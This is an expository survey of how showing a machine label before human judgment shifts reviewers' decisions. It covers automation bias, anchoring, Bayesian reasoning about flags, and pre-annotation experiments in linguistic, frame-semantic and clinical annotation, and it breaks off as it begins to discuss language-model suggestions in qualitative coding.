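# Effects of showing a machine label before humans judge a text

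## How a machine label can move a judgment, and how the effect is measured

Content moderators decide whether messages break a platform's rules, fact-checkers decide whether claims are true, and annotators sort sentences into categories that developers use to train and test language models. In much of this work, a model has already labelled the text, and the person sees its label on the same screen. This saves time, but it also means that the people many organisations rely on to catch the model's mistakes see its label before they give their own.

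Suppose a moderator has to label the message "Park across my drive again and you'll regret it" as "threat" or "not a threat", and a tag beside it reads "threat, 87%". Careful people could disagree about this message. The questions here are how far the tag shifts the moderator's choice and whether the shift makes the answer better or worse.

Research on this question comes from linguistics, medicine, aviation and economics, and each field has its own vocabulary. Here, the *reviewer* is the person who judges the text, and the *machine label* is the category, score or verdict that a model has assigned to it. *Pre-annotations* are machine labels added to a batch of texts in advance for reviewers to accept or correct. In *label-first presentation*, the reviewer sees the machine label before answering. In *judgment-first presentation*, the reviewer records an answer, then sees the label and may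 revise the answer. An *unassisted baseline* is a set of judgments of the same texts by comparable reviewers who see no machine label. The *gold standard* is the set of labels that researchers treat as correct. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 87 of every 100 messages it tags "threat, 87%" are threats.

### Anchoring, automation bias and rational updating

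Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value seen beforehand, whatever its source. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. Subjects watched the wheel spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for subjects who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. Payment for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product equal to 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250 when it was written as 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 when it was written from 1 upwards.

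If anchoring explains the effect of a machine label, the reviewer starts from the label and adjusts too little. Any prior value should then influence the judgment, even a random one or one of unknown origin. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) came close to testing this. Its reviewers corrected grammatical annotations without knowing whether a person or a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, had produced them, and the corrected versions were still biased towards the parser's output. The wheel-of-fortune experiment applies less closely to the word "threat" than to the figure of 87%, because a category gives the reviewer no scale along which to adjust.

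Automation bias means accepting a machine's output in place of one's own checking. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase to work by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues with pilots in simulated flight. Mosier defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software. The definition covers errors of omission, such as when a moderator passes a real threat because no tag drew attention to it, and errors of commission, such as when a moderator removes a harmless joke because it was tagged "threat".

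Skitka's *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA, describes an early experiment with an unaided control group. Eighty students worked through a flight simulation in which 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, called for a button press. Half of the students had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six events and gave wrong directives on six others. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below its true 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors.

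In a later study in the same report, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while its gauges indicated a fault in the other. The students were told how reliable each source was. They mostly went with the more reliable one and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka inferred that people who follow a wrong directive have usually failed to look at the other evidence; if they had looked at it and discounted it, the students in this study would also have preferred the computer. For a reviewer of messages, the other evidence is the text of the message, so automation bias predicts shallower reading, missed threats among untagged messages, and a smaller effect when the procedure makes the reviewer read first. Telling reviewers to check may not be enough. When Skitka told students that they must verify every directive, the students followed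 about as many wrong ones as before, and adding a second crew member made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error did help, reducing the number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

Alberdi and colleagues warn against attributing all such errors to complacency. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and found that it could increase errors even among readers who said they distrusted it. Dismissing false prompts takes time, which leaves less for the rest of the image. A reader who expects a prompt may also demand stronger signs before acting without one. Earlier studies of the software had reported a benefit or no effect on average, even though some readers made fewer errors on some cases and others made more errors on other cases.

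Rational updating explains movement towards the label as a sensible use of evidence, not a mistake. The label is evidence because it comes from a system that is right more often than chance. This explanation predicts that reviewers will move further for an accurate model than for a poor one, further when they are unsure than when they are sure, and not at all for a label they know to be random.

### What a flag is worth

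Suppose 1% of messages are threats, and a model flags 90% of the threats and 5% of the harmless messages. Among 10,000 messages, the model flags 90 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless messages. So 90 of the 585 flagged messages are threats, or about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds. The starting odds of a threat are 1 to 99, and a flag is 18 times as likely on a threat as on a harmless message (90% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99.

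A flag raises the probability of a threat from 1% to about 15%, so a reviewer who ignored it would discard good evidence. Yet about 85% of flags are false alarms, even though the model labels roughly 95% of all messages correctly. A missing flag lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%. If a moderator's queue contains only flagged messages, each one already has about a 15% probability of being a threat, and its flag adds no further information.

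People handle such starting rates badly. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which subjects read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The odds should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of more than five, but the answers were essentially the same. A moderator who reasons this way and hears that "the model catches 90% of threats" will think a flagged message has about a 90% chance of being a threat.

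The reviewer also reads the message. Suppose that, working alone, she perceives a threat in 80% of real threats and 10% of harmless messages. If her mistakes were independent of the model's, then among the 585 flagged messages she would perceive a threat in 72 of the 90 real ones and about 50 of the 495 harmless ones. When she and the model both classified a message as a threat, they would be right 59% of the time. But they judge the same words, so both are likely to misclassify a harmless message that contains "you'll regret it". If she misreads 40% of the wrongly flagged messages, she raises 198 false alarms, and the joint verdict is right only 27% of the time. Her overall error rates could be the same in both cases, but her agreement with the model is much weaker evidence of a threat in the second.

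Correlation neglect is economists' term for failing to account for the correlation between sources. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. Tversky and Kahneman noted earlier that redundant inputs raise people's confidence in a prediction while lowering its accuracy.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when neglecting shared evidence makes a label harmful. In their model, the person and the machine each hold a set of cues, and the overlap is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has. A person who neglects the overlap adds the machine's evidence to her own as if all of it were new, perhaps scaled down by a trust factor. With full trust, a weak model starts to make her less accurate once the overlap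 exceeds one half. At an overlap of 90%, the machine must hold at least 80% as much evidence as the person before its label helps her. Their formulas imply that if a reviewer is right 80% of the time alone, combining her judgment with a model's label is the best option only when the model is between about 77% and 81% accurate. Below that range she does better alone, and above it the model does better alone.

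When measured, people are less credulous than these examples might suggest. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a 2025 experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions and then saw a reply from one of two language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, although the workers gave the machine's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was small, 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The questions tested school and university knowledge that a model may have and a worker may lack. A one-line message contains much less that only the person or only the machine could know, so the overlap in moderation is probably higher.

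Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found both errors together among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with an image classifier. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading. Average diagnostic quality did not improve, though the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In their analysis, giving the machine too little weight can never by itself make assistance harmful. Ignoring the overlap can. (They use "automation bias" for giving the machine too much weight relative to one's own evidence, which is a narrower idea than failing to check.)

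All these calculations assume that the model's error rates are known, but a reviewer who sees only the word "threat" does not know them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that there is then no single rational answer without further assumptions about how she thinks the labels arise. They asked 377 people to judge whether faces in photographs belonged to someone over 21, before and after seeing an image model's recommendation, and collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the recommendations alone were right 76.3% of the time. People who were almost sure that a person was under 21 put the chance of "over" at 2.5% on average, and raised it to 32% when the model recommended "over". Bayes' rule with the model's actual hit rates would have raised it only to about 7%, if their initial confidence was justified. People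 who started just below 50% moved 8 points, whereas the same rule would have moved them about 24. Rational updating predicts larger moves near 50% than near certainty, unless people privately knew that their near-certainty was unreliable.

### The accuracy identity

Whatever goes on in the reviewer's mind, the result obeys a simple identity:

assisted accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Here a is the accuracy of the machine label, c is the reviewer's accuracy on texts where the label is right, and w is her accuracy on texts where it is wrong. Suppose reviewers judge 80% of texts correctly without labels, and with labels they judge 90% of the correctly labelled texts and 40% of the wrongly labelled ones correctly. If the model is 90% accurate, 1,000 texts divide as follows.

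| Reviewer's final answer | Machine label right (900 texts) | Machine label wrong (100 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 40 |
| Wrong | 90 | 60 |

Assisted accuracy is 85%, five points above the baseline, even though reviewers miss most of the model's errors. The break-even point is a model accuracy (a) of 80%, where 0.9a + 0.4(1 − a) equals the baseline of 0.8. If the model is right only 70% of the time, assisted accuracy drops to 75%, and the reviewers would do better without it. The break-even point stays at 80% only while c (0.9) and w (0.4) don't change. Reviewers who notice that a model has got worse may check it more, which raises w.

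Skitka's counts show the same trade-off in real data. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with the aid responded correctly to 83.03, and students without it to 71.85. Subtracting these from the totals gives about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it on the other 12 events. Together, the gain of about 11 and the loss of about 6 account for the overall improvement from 83.68 to 88.67. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with a control group that had no decision support, reports greater harm from bad advice. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. If both kinds of case were equally hard without support, the software would need to be right about 60% of the time to avoid net harm.

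Two measures follow from the identity. *Under-reliance* is answering wrongly when the machine label is right. Its rate is 1 − c, or 10% in the invented case. *Over-reliance* is doing worse than the unassisted baseline on texts where the machine label is wrong. Measuring it requires both w and the unassisted accuracy on those same texts, because texts that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. If unassisted reviewers get 80% of the 100 mislabeled texts right, the labels have lowered accuracy on them by 40 points. If unassisted reviewers get only 60% right, the drop is 20 points, and comparing w with the overall baseline would wrongly put it at 40.

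Over-reliance in this sense is a measured loss, but it can be a reasonable choice. A reviewer who accepts every label from the 90% model scores 90%, better than the assisted reviewers at 85% and the unassisted ones at 80%, but she gets every wrongly labelled text wrong. Accepting every label is a good choice if she cannot tell which labels are wrong and only the number of right answers counts, but it is useless if her employer wants her to find the model's errors.

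In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the machine's answer. They compare this with the share in which a rational decision-maker with the same information would adopt it. They reject the common standard, which treats reliance as appropriate when a person accepts right recommendations and refuses wrong ones. They then divide lost accuracy into the part that comes from following the machine too often or too seldom and the part that comes from following it on the wrong items. The method needs the answer each reviewer gave before seeing the label, so it can't be applied directly to data from reviewers who saw the label first.

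### Agreement and the unassisted baseline

Many projects record only how often reviewers accept the machine label, which cannot show whether the label is doing harm. In the invented case, final answers match the label on 870 texts of 1,000. Both are right on 810 of these and, because there are only two categories, both are wrong on the other 60. If reviewers did not see the label and their errors were independent of the model's, 740 answers would match. Showing the label therefore raises agreement by 13 points and accuracy by 5. If the model were 70% accurate, agreement would rise by 19 points, from 62% to 81%, but accuracy would fall by 5. A manager who looked only at agreement would think the second model was helping more.

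Inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which reviewers give the same label to the same text (sometimes corrected for chance), has a related weakness, since two people who accept the same wrong tag agree perfectly. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, caution that studies which judge pre-annotation by this measure may overstate its quality. In their own experiment, they gave 2,784 online workers figures on greenhouse-gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, and asked whether each was correct. The researchers had planted the errors, which gave them a gold standard for counting both undercorrection (wrong figures accepted) and overcorrection (right figures rejected). Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Because every worker saw a suggestion, there is no baseline to show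 whether the suggestions swayed them or whether they would have broken the same rules when filling in the figures from scratch.

Researchers can separate those possibilities only with a baseline of unassisted judgments. They can assign reviewers at random to work with or without the label. They can also have each reviewer judge the same items under both conditions, as Agarwal and colleagues did with one group of radiologists, leaving at least two weeks between readings so that memory of the first would fade. Asking reviewers to judge each item before they see its label provides a baseline for every item with little extra work, but the reviewers then look at each item twice, and a revision may result partly from the second look. Time pressure and workload must also match across conditions, or the comparison will include their effects as well as the label's.

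Gold-standard annotations also need protection from the influence of machine labels. Berzak and colleagues scored one parser on 360 sentences against two sets of annotations. The parser's placement and labelling matched the annotations for 82.3% of words when people had written the annotations and other people had checked them, and for 89.2% when people had made the annotations by correcting the parser's own output.

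## Linguistic annotation from scratch compared with correcting machine output

Linguists have compared correcting machine labels with annotating from scratch since the early 1990s. They build large collections of sentences with a grammatical label on every word, which they use to study language and train software. Labelling millions of words by hand is slow and expensive.

Most of these experiments concern one of two tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the reviewer gives each word a category, such as noun or adverb. In dependency parsing, the reviewer links each word to the word it depends on, its head, and names the relation between them. The table shows both for "Managers always buck up nervous newcomers", shortened from an example in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993).

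| Word | Part of speech | Head | Relation to head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | plural noun | buck | subject |
| always | adverb | buck | adverbial |
| buck | present-tense verb | none | root of the sentence |
| up | particle | buck | part of the verb |
| nervous | adjective | newcomers | modifier |
| newcomers | plural noun | buck | object |

The tagger first labelled "up" in this sentence as a preposition, as in "run up a hill", and a reviewer changed it to a particle, as in "run up a bill". The error is easy to miss because "up" is often a preposition. Researchers score a tagger by the share of words with the right category. They score a parser by the labelled attachment score, which is the share of words with both the right head and the right relation, or by the unlabelled attachment score, which is the share with the right head.

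Most of the taggers and parsers in these experiments are now obsolete, and their error rates don't indicate those of current models. The experiments are still useful as evidence about reviewers. Trained annotators checked a plausible machine answer for every word, and several experiments compared the results with annotation done by hand on the same kind of text.

### The Penn Treebank experiment

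The Penn Treebank is a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English. At the start of the project, Marcus and colleagues gave eight texts of 2,000 words each to four reviewers with graduate training in linguistics. Each reviewer tagged four texts by hand and then corrected the output of PARTS, a statistical tagger from AT&T Bell Labs, on the other four.

Correcting machine tags took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, while tagging by hand took 44. Pairs of reviewers disagreed on 4.1% of words when correcting and 7.2% when tagging by hand. Measured against a benchmark, the error rate was 4.0% for corrected texts and 5.4% for hand-tagged texts. Later papers, including that of Berzak and colleagues, give the agreement as 96.5% for correcting and 92.8% for tagging by hand. The 96.5% figure excludes one text that contained many instances of a symbol standing for chemical and other formulas.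 The reviewers had no rule for tagging this symbol and had tagged it differently from one another.

The design gave correction some advantages. The reviewers had trained for 15 hours on correcting and only six on tagging, and they all did their tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they corrected. The benchmark may also have favored correction, because Marcus and colleagues made it by converting the existing tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection, and then correcting them by hand. PARTS was trained on Brown Corpus tags too, so in a doubtful case a reviewer who kept its tag was probably more likely to match the benchmark. And since everyone corrected the same machine labels, some of the extra agreement could come from errors that several people left in place. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain why correction took half the time, but they could explain much of the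 1.4-point gain in accuracy.

Correction became the usual method all the same. Berzak and colleagues list German, French and Arabic treebanks among the projects that adopted it.

### Taggers of different quality

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) studied how good a tagger must be before its output is worth correcting. They trained the same program on samples of 10 to 37,990 Penn Treebank sentences, producing eight taggers with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two reviewers corrected the output in a plain text editor. Both knew linguistics well, but neither was a linguist or a native speaker of English.

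The two reviewers needed about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to annotate ten sentences by hand, but both needed only about 2.5 minutes to correct the best tagger's output. Only the worst tagger made correction significantly slower. A tagger with 81.6% accuracy, trained on 50 sentences, saved about as much time as the best one. Fort and Sagot suggest that reading time is the same whatever the tagger's quality, while fixing time is proportional to the number of errors, so reading takes most of the time when there are fewer than a certain number of errors. The times alone do not show whether the reviewers corrected errors quickly or left some uncorrected.

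Fort and Sagot had both reviewers tag 50 sentences by hand and later correct machine labels on the same sentences. Half of the labels came from the best tagger and half from the one that was 81.6% accurate. The table shows the percentage of words on which each reviewer's tags matched the Penn Treebank.

| Tagger corrected | Reviewer 1, by hand | Reviewer 1, correcting | Reviewer 2, by hand | Reviewer 2, correcting |
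|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.4% accurate | 98.4 | 98.2 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| 81.6% accurate | 98.1 | 95.8 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

Reviewer 2, who was less accurate throughout, did better correcting either tagger's output than working from scratch. Reviewer 1, who had tagged text before, gained nothing from the good tagger and lost 2.3 points with the poor one. Each figure is based on about 500 words, so that loss amounts to only about a dozen words. Still, Reviewer 1 was seeing the sentences for the second time, which should have helped.

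Fort and Sagot thought the mistakes Reviewer 1 left in the poor tagger's output were so obvious that they must have come from lapses of concentration, and both reviewers said they had concentrated less when correcting. Reviewer 1's errors were scattered when annotating by hand but more systematic when correcting the best tagger's output, where they included several past participles tagged as adjectives, a mistake this tagger tended to make. Agreement between the two reviewers, corrected for chance, was 0.947 by hand, 0.944 with the poor tagger and 0.983 with the best. Some of the increase with the best tagger may therefore be agreement on its mistakes.

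In *First Results in a Study Evaluating Pre-annotation and Correction Propagation*, Felt, Ringger and colleagues (2012) looked for the same thresholds when reviewers analysed the forms of words in classical Syriac. In their preliminary analysis, pre-annotation made reviewers more accurate if at least 60% of the labels were right, and faster if at least 80% were. The 80% threshold fits Fort and Sagot's timings, in which pre-annotation saved less time when label accuracy fell from 81.6% to 66.5%.

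### Three gold standards for the same sentences

In all these experiments, the reviewers who corrected existing labels were correcting machine output, so the results cannot separate the effect of a machine label from the effect of any existing label. Berzak and colleagues separated the two by also giving reviewers human annotations to correct.

Their five annotators were MIT students, three majoring in linguistics and two in engineering with a linguistics minor. After two months of training, they had spent five months annotating English written by learners, completing about 800 sentences each and reviewing about as many. The experiment used 360 sentences, or 6,979 words and punctuation marks, from essays by upper-intermediate learners. For each sentence, the students took different roles at random. One annotated the sentence from scratch, a second reviewed that annotation, a third reviewed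 the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. This produced three gold standards for the same sentences, and the fifth student later judged between them.

Berzak and colleagues hid the source of each annotation and made passive approval difficult. Every line ended in a hash sign, and the reviewer had to either delete it to approve the word or type a correction after it.

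The labelled attachment scores of the two parsers depended heavily on which gold standard the researchers used.

| Gold standard made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| a human annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, scored equally well against the human-based standard, but Turbo led by 4.3 points against the Turbo-based standard and RBG led by 3.5 against the RBG-based one. A researcher with only one of the parser-based standards would therefore have wrongly concluded that one parser was better. Each parser also scored two to three points higher against the standard based on the other parser than against the human-based one, because the two parsers make some of the same choices and reviewers of either parser's output had left these unchanged. Correcting any parser's output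 to make a standard can therefore raise the measured performance of parsers in general.

Turbo's output differed from the human-based standard on 17.7% of words, but its reviewers changed only 10.8% of words, so they must have left at least 39% of the differences unchanged. Some of these were probably defensible alternatives rather than errors. In a separate experiment on 300 newspaper sentences, Berzak and colleagues had two students annotate each sentence from scratch and two others review the results, and the reviewed versions still differed on 9.7% of words.

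The fifth student ranked the competing answers wherever the gold standards differed, without knowing their sources. The judgments favored the human-based version over the Turbo-based one in 64% of disagreements about a word's head, and over the RBG-based one in 61%. Preferences on parts of speech and relations went the same way, though the difference for RBG's parts of speech was not statistically significant.

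These percentages cover only the disputed words. The human-based and Turbo-based standards gave different heads to 444 words, and at a 64% preference rate, the human-based head was preferred for about 284 of them and the Turbo-based head for about 160. The net loss from starting with Turbo is therefore about 124 words, or 1.8% of the text. Turbo's unlabelled attachment score, which also measures the choice of heads, rose by 4.6 points. By this estimate, correcting the parser's output distorted the parser's score more than it harmed the annotation.

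The damage was concentrated in errors that only one parser made. When a reviewer had approved a label that appeared in neither the other parser's output nor the human-based standard, judges preferred the human version in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. When both parsers had proposed the approved label, judges preferred the human version in only 52% of cases for parts of speech and relations, and in 58% for heads, which is still statistically significant.

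Reviewers who don't know that an annotation came from a parser cannot defer to it because a machine made it. Hiding the source therefore counts in favour of anchoring, and against trust in machines, as the cause. It doesn't rule out rational updating, because these students had spent months reviewing annotations by trained people and could reasonably give some credit to one of unknown origin. They may also have recognised a parser's typical mistakes. The hash sign meant they had to act on every word, but they could still do so without reading carefully.

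The human-based standard was also a reviewed annotation. Its reviewers kept the first annotator's head and relation for 94.8% of words, and anchoring may also explain some of those approvals. The experiment therefore compares correcting a person's work with correcting a machine's, without testing one person's unreviewed annotation against corrected machine output.

### Faster work without a measured loss

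Six years later, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2022), a study from Prague, reached a much more favourable conclusion about pre-annotation. Four annotators parsed eight Czech texts of 1,250 words each. For every text, two annotators corrected a parser's output and two worked from scratch, and the pairs swapped roles from text to text. The parser, UDPipe 2 combined with a Czech language model, had a labelled attachment score of about 91% on similar material, and a somewhat lower score here because the annotation rules had changed.

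Without other aids, the annotators reached a labelled attachment score of 95.0% when correcting parser output and 94.5% when annotating from scratch. Their unlabelled score was 96.5% in both conditions. Chance-corrected agreement on relations was 0.99 when they corrected and 0.96 when they annotated from scratch. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the parser's influence on both annotators. Over the whole experiment, annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting.

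Two further aids together raised accuracy more than pre-annotation did. The first, automatic checks for combinations that the rules forbid, did not help by itself. The second was an existing manual annotation of the sentence's meaning, shown alongside. With both aids, annotators' labelled scores rose to 96.6% when correcting machine output and 96.8% when working from scratch. Mikulová and colleagues estimate that pre-annotation with both aids will cut one pass through two million words from 5,400 hours to 3,400.

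The total can stay unchanged even when reviewers miss many of the parser's errors. If the parser was right on 90% of words, reviewers who kept all of its right labels would need to fix only half of the wrong ones to reach 95%. If they spoiled 2% of the right labels, they would need to fix about two-thirds of the wrong ones. So between a third and a half of the parser's errors could have survived, with the time and attention saved elsewhere making up for them. Turbo's reviewers left 39% of differences alone, which falls in that range. Mikulová and colleagues have published every individual annotation, so anyone could count the surviving errors.

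A Norwegian experiment also found large time savings but could not measure accuracy. Skjærholt (2013), in *Influence of preprocessing on dependency syntax annotation*, timed two trained linguists at the National Library of Norway as they annotated 2,354 newspaper sentences. Each block of ten sentences came with analyses from one of three parsers or from a crude baseline that attached every word to the one before it, and the linguists did not know which. The parsers were trained on Danish, Swedish and Norwegian text, and their labelled attachment scores on Norwegian were 46.7%, 68.1% and 83.5% respectively. The Danish-trained parser halved the annotation time compared with the baseline, and the Norwegian-trained parser halved it again.

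Both linguists annotated the first 400 sentences of one text. They agreed on the head and relation of 94.0% of words with the Danish-trained parser and 95.3% with the Norwegian-trained one. Skjærholt took these similar rates as a sign that a better parser did not unduly influence them. That inference is weak, because both linguists were correcting the same output and could have left the same errors in place with every parser. With the baseline, whose output almost nobody could mistake for a real analysis, they agreed on 99.1% of words. As Skjærholt notes, this would be worrying if it held for more text, but it comes from only ten sentences.

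### Why the results differ

Parser accuracy probably explains part of the gap between the Czech result and Berzak and colleagues' result. Turbo and RBG were wrong on about 18% of words by the human-based standard, and the Czech parser on perhaps 10%, so its reviewers had far fewer wrong labels to overlook. But accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because Felt and colleagues found gains with labels that were only 60% right, and in Fort and Sagot's experiment one reviewer had a loss and the other a small gain with the same 81.6% accurate tagger.

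The domain of the text seems to matter mostly because it affects the parser's accuracy. The Turbo and RBG parsers were trained on web text but used on learners' essays full of grammatical mistakes. Berzak and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on corrected versions of the essays. The Czech parser scored less than half a point lower on the new domain than on the kind of text it was trained on.

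The results more likely differ because the teams made different comparisons. In the experiment by Berzak and colleagues, two people worked on every sentence of the human-based standard, while one person and a parser worked on each of the others. In the newspaper experiment, review by a second person raised agreement between annotations made by hand from 88.3% to 90.3%. Marcus and colleagues and Mikulová and colleagues compared correction with the unchecked work of a single annotator. Correcting a good parser's output may well match one person working alone but fall short of two people working in turn. The Czech result is more relevant to a project manager who can pay for only one pass, and the MIT result to someone building a gold standard for comparing parsers.

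The Czech team's own gold standard could have hidden a loss of accuracy, but probably not a large one. The people who set the annotation rules made it by comparing all four annotations of each text and resolving the differences. If both reviewers had accepted a wrong label, at least one of the two annotators working by hand would usually have given another answer, and the error would have been discussed. An error that all four shared would have counted as correct, and in a disputed case, two identical answers taken from the parser might have looked more convincing than they should. The statistical uncertainty on each accuracy figure was about half a point, so a net loss of nearly two points in the choice of heads, like the one the MIT judgments imply, would probably have been visible.

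### Annotating meaning and medical records

Labels for meaning leave more room for choice than labels for grammar. In the theory behind the FrameNet database, a frame is a type of scene with its participants, such as a sale with a buyer, a seller and goods. Annotators decide which frame a word evokes and then mark the participants. The Brazilian branch of FrameNet offers 1,429 frames, and more than one may fit the same word.

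*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) tested correction on 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. Five annotators first worked from scratch, then corrected the output of LOME, a parser built on a language model, on sentences they had not annotated before. Correction saved little time, taking 13 minutes a sentence instead of 15. But it produced more annotations, 160 per document compared with 129 from scratch, so the suggestions may have drawn annotators' attention to words they would otherwise have overlooked.

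The reviewers left only 6.6% of LOME's annotations untouched and deleted 19.7%. Even so, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, their corrected versions were closer to LOME's output (0.78) than to what another person had produced by hand (0.75). There was no second manual annotation to show how similar two people's work would be, so some of this closeness may be ordinary variation between annotators. A clearer trace of the machine appears in what the reviewers left out. LOME does not mark participants that a sentence implies without naming them. Annotators marked 96% of the required participants by hand and 91% when correcting, though the decline varied a lot between documents. (All five annotators were also authors of the paper.)

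An earlier experiment on frames, by Ines Rehbein and colleagues in 2009, had more reassuring results. As Belcavello and colleagues describe it, pre-annotation improved quality overall but did not significantly reduce the time taken. Reviewers also made the same kinds of mistake whether they started from nothing, a parser's output, or a correct annotation with errors inserted by the researchers. Fort and Sagot point out, however, that the annotators improved during the experiment, and that Rehbein and colleagues had to exclude some of the results before the gain in quality appeared.

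In medical text, the usual task is to find named entities such as drugs, diseases or patient names. Most words carry no label, so a reviewer can miss an entity because the machine did not mark it. Fort and Sagot report that Fort had seen annotators in earlier work prefer what was already marked and overlook the rest.

Clinical projects have reported savings in time, with mixed effects on quality. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (2021), two annotators marked identifying details in pathology reports, and pre-annotation made them faster with little difference in quality. The paper warns that a different tool might lower quality. In *SemClinBr* (2022), a project on Portuguese clinical notes, an annotation assistant suggested labels from a medical vocabulary and from terms that annotators had labelled before. It saved time but also helped spread inconsistencies through the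 collection.

*Digital Registrar* (2026) applied the test to a large language model that drafted structured summaries of cancer pathology reports. Two pathologists edited the drafts, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.844 across 41 kinds of field. To check for anchoring, both pathologists then annotated 196 of the cases again without the draft. Agreement was unchanged in 72 of 93 comparisons, and the average change was 0.015. The drafts are therefore unlikely to have greatly inflated agreement. The result is weaker evidence that the drafts did not influence the answers, because agreement can stay the same when both pathologists' answers change, and the pathologists may have remembered some of the drafts they had edited.

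### Limiting the pull of a single machine

Berzak and colleagues found that most of the harm came from errors peculiar to one parser. As a compromise, they propose that reviewers check only the labels on which several parsers agree and annotate everything else from scratch. The Turbo and RBG parsers agreed on both head and relation for 87% of words, so about one word in eight would need annotating from scratch. Reviewing the parsers' labels for the other words would preserve most of the time saving.

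The proposal is promising but untested, and it would not remove the whole effect. Judges still preferred the human-based version when both parsers had proposed the same head. The preference was weak, but there were many such cases, and by the published counts they account for about a third of the net loss in heads from approved parser labels. Turbo and RBG were also trained on the same treebank, so a reviewer could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

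Skeppstedt (2013), in *Annotating named entities in clinical text by combining pre-annotation and active learning*, suggests showing the reviewer two alternative machine annotations and hiding which one the system considers more likely. The reviewer then has to choose between them instead of accepting the top answer by default. An entity that both alternatives miss would still be easy to overlook.

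Projects on less-studied languages still rely on correction, though somewhat selectively. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025) gave annotators of Tagalog sentences machine labels for parts of speech and dictionary forms, but not for dependency relations, because models trained on simpler Tagalog text made too many errors there. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a treebank of medieval Latin built in rounds. After the first round, a model trained on the batches people have already corrected labels each new batch. This should reduce the number of corrections as the work goes on, but the effects of anchoring can also accumulate, because a wrong label that a reviewer approves in one round becomes training data for the model that labels the next.

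## Language-model suggestions in the coding of conversations and opinions

Social scientists sort interviews, meetings and online posts into categories so that they can count the reasons and opinions people give. They call this coding, and they call the list of categories and definitions a codebook. A remark can fit several categories or none, whereas it is usually clear from grammar whether a word is a noun or a verb. In a recorded conversation about the pandemic in New York, a resident praised a place called Phipps: "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, labelled this as an employer influencing a health decision. A reviewer could accept that label, prefer one for community organisations or useful resources, or apply none, since the speaker mentions no health decision.

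Researchers must decide which machine labels are wrong before they can measure over-reliance on them. Without deciding this, they can still measure how far reviewers' labels move towards the model's, and how that movement changes the counts, scores and classifiers based on the reviewers' labels.

### Suggested themes for community conversations

The remark about Phipps comes from an experiment that Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara report in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They preregistered it, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting data. It involved 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations, although they report 350 annotators in the abstract of the published version.

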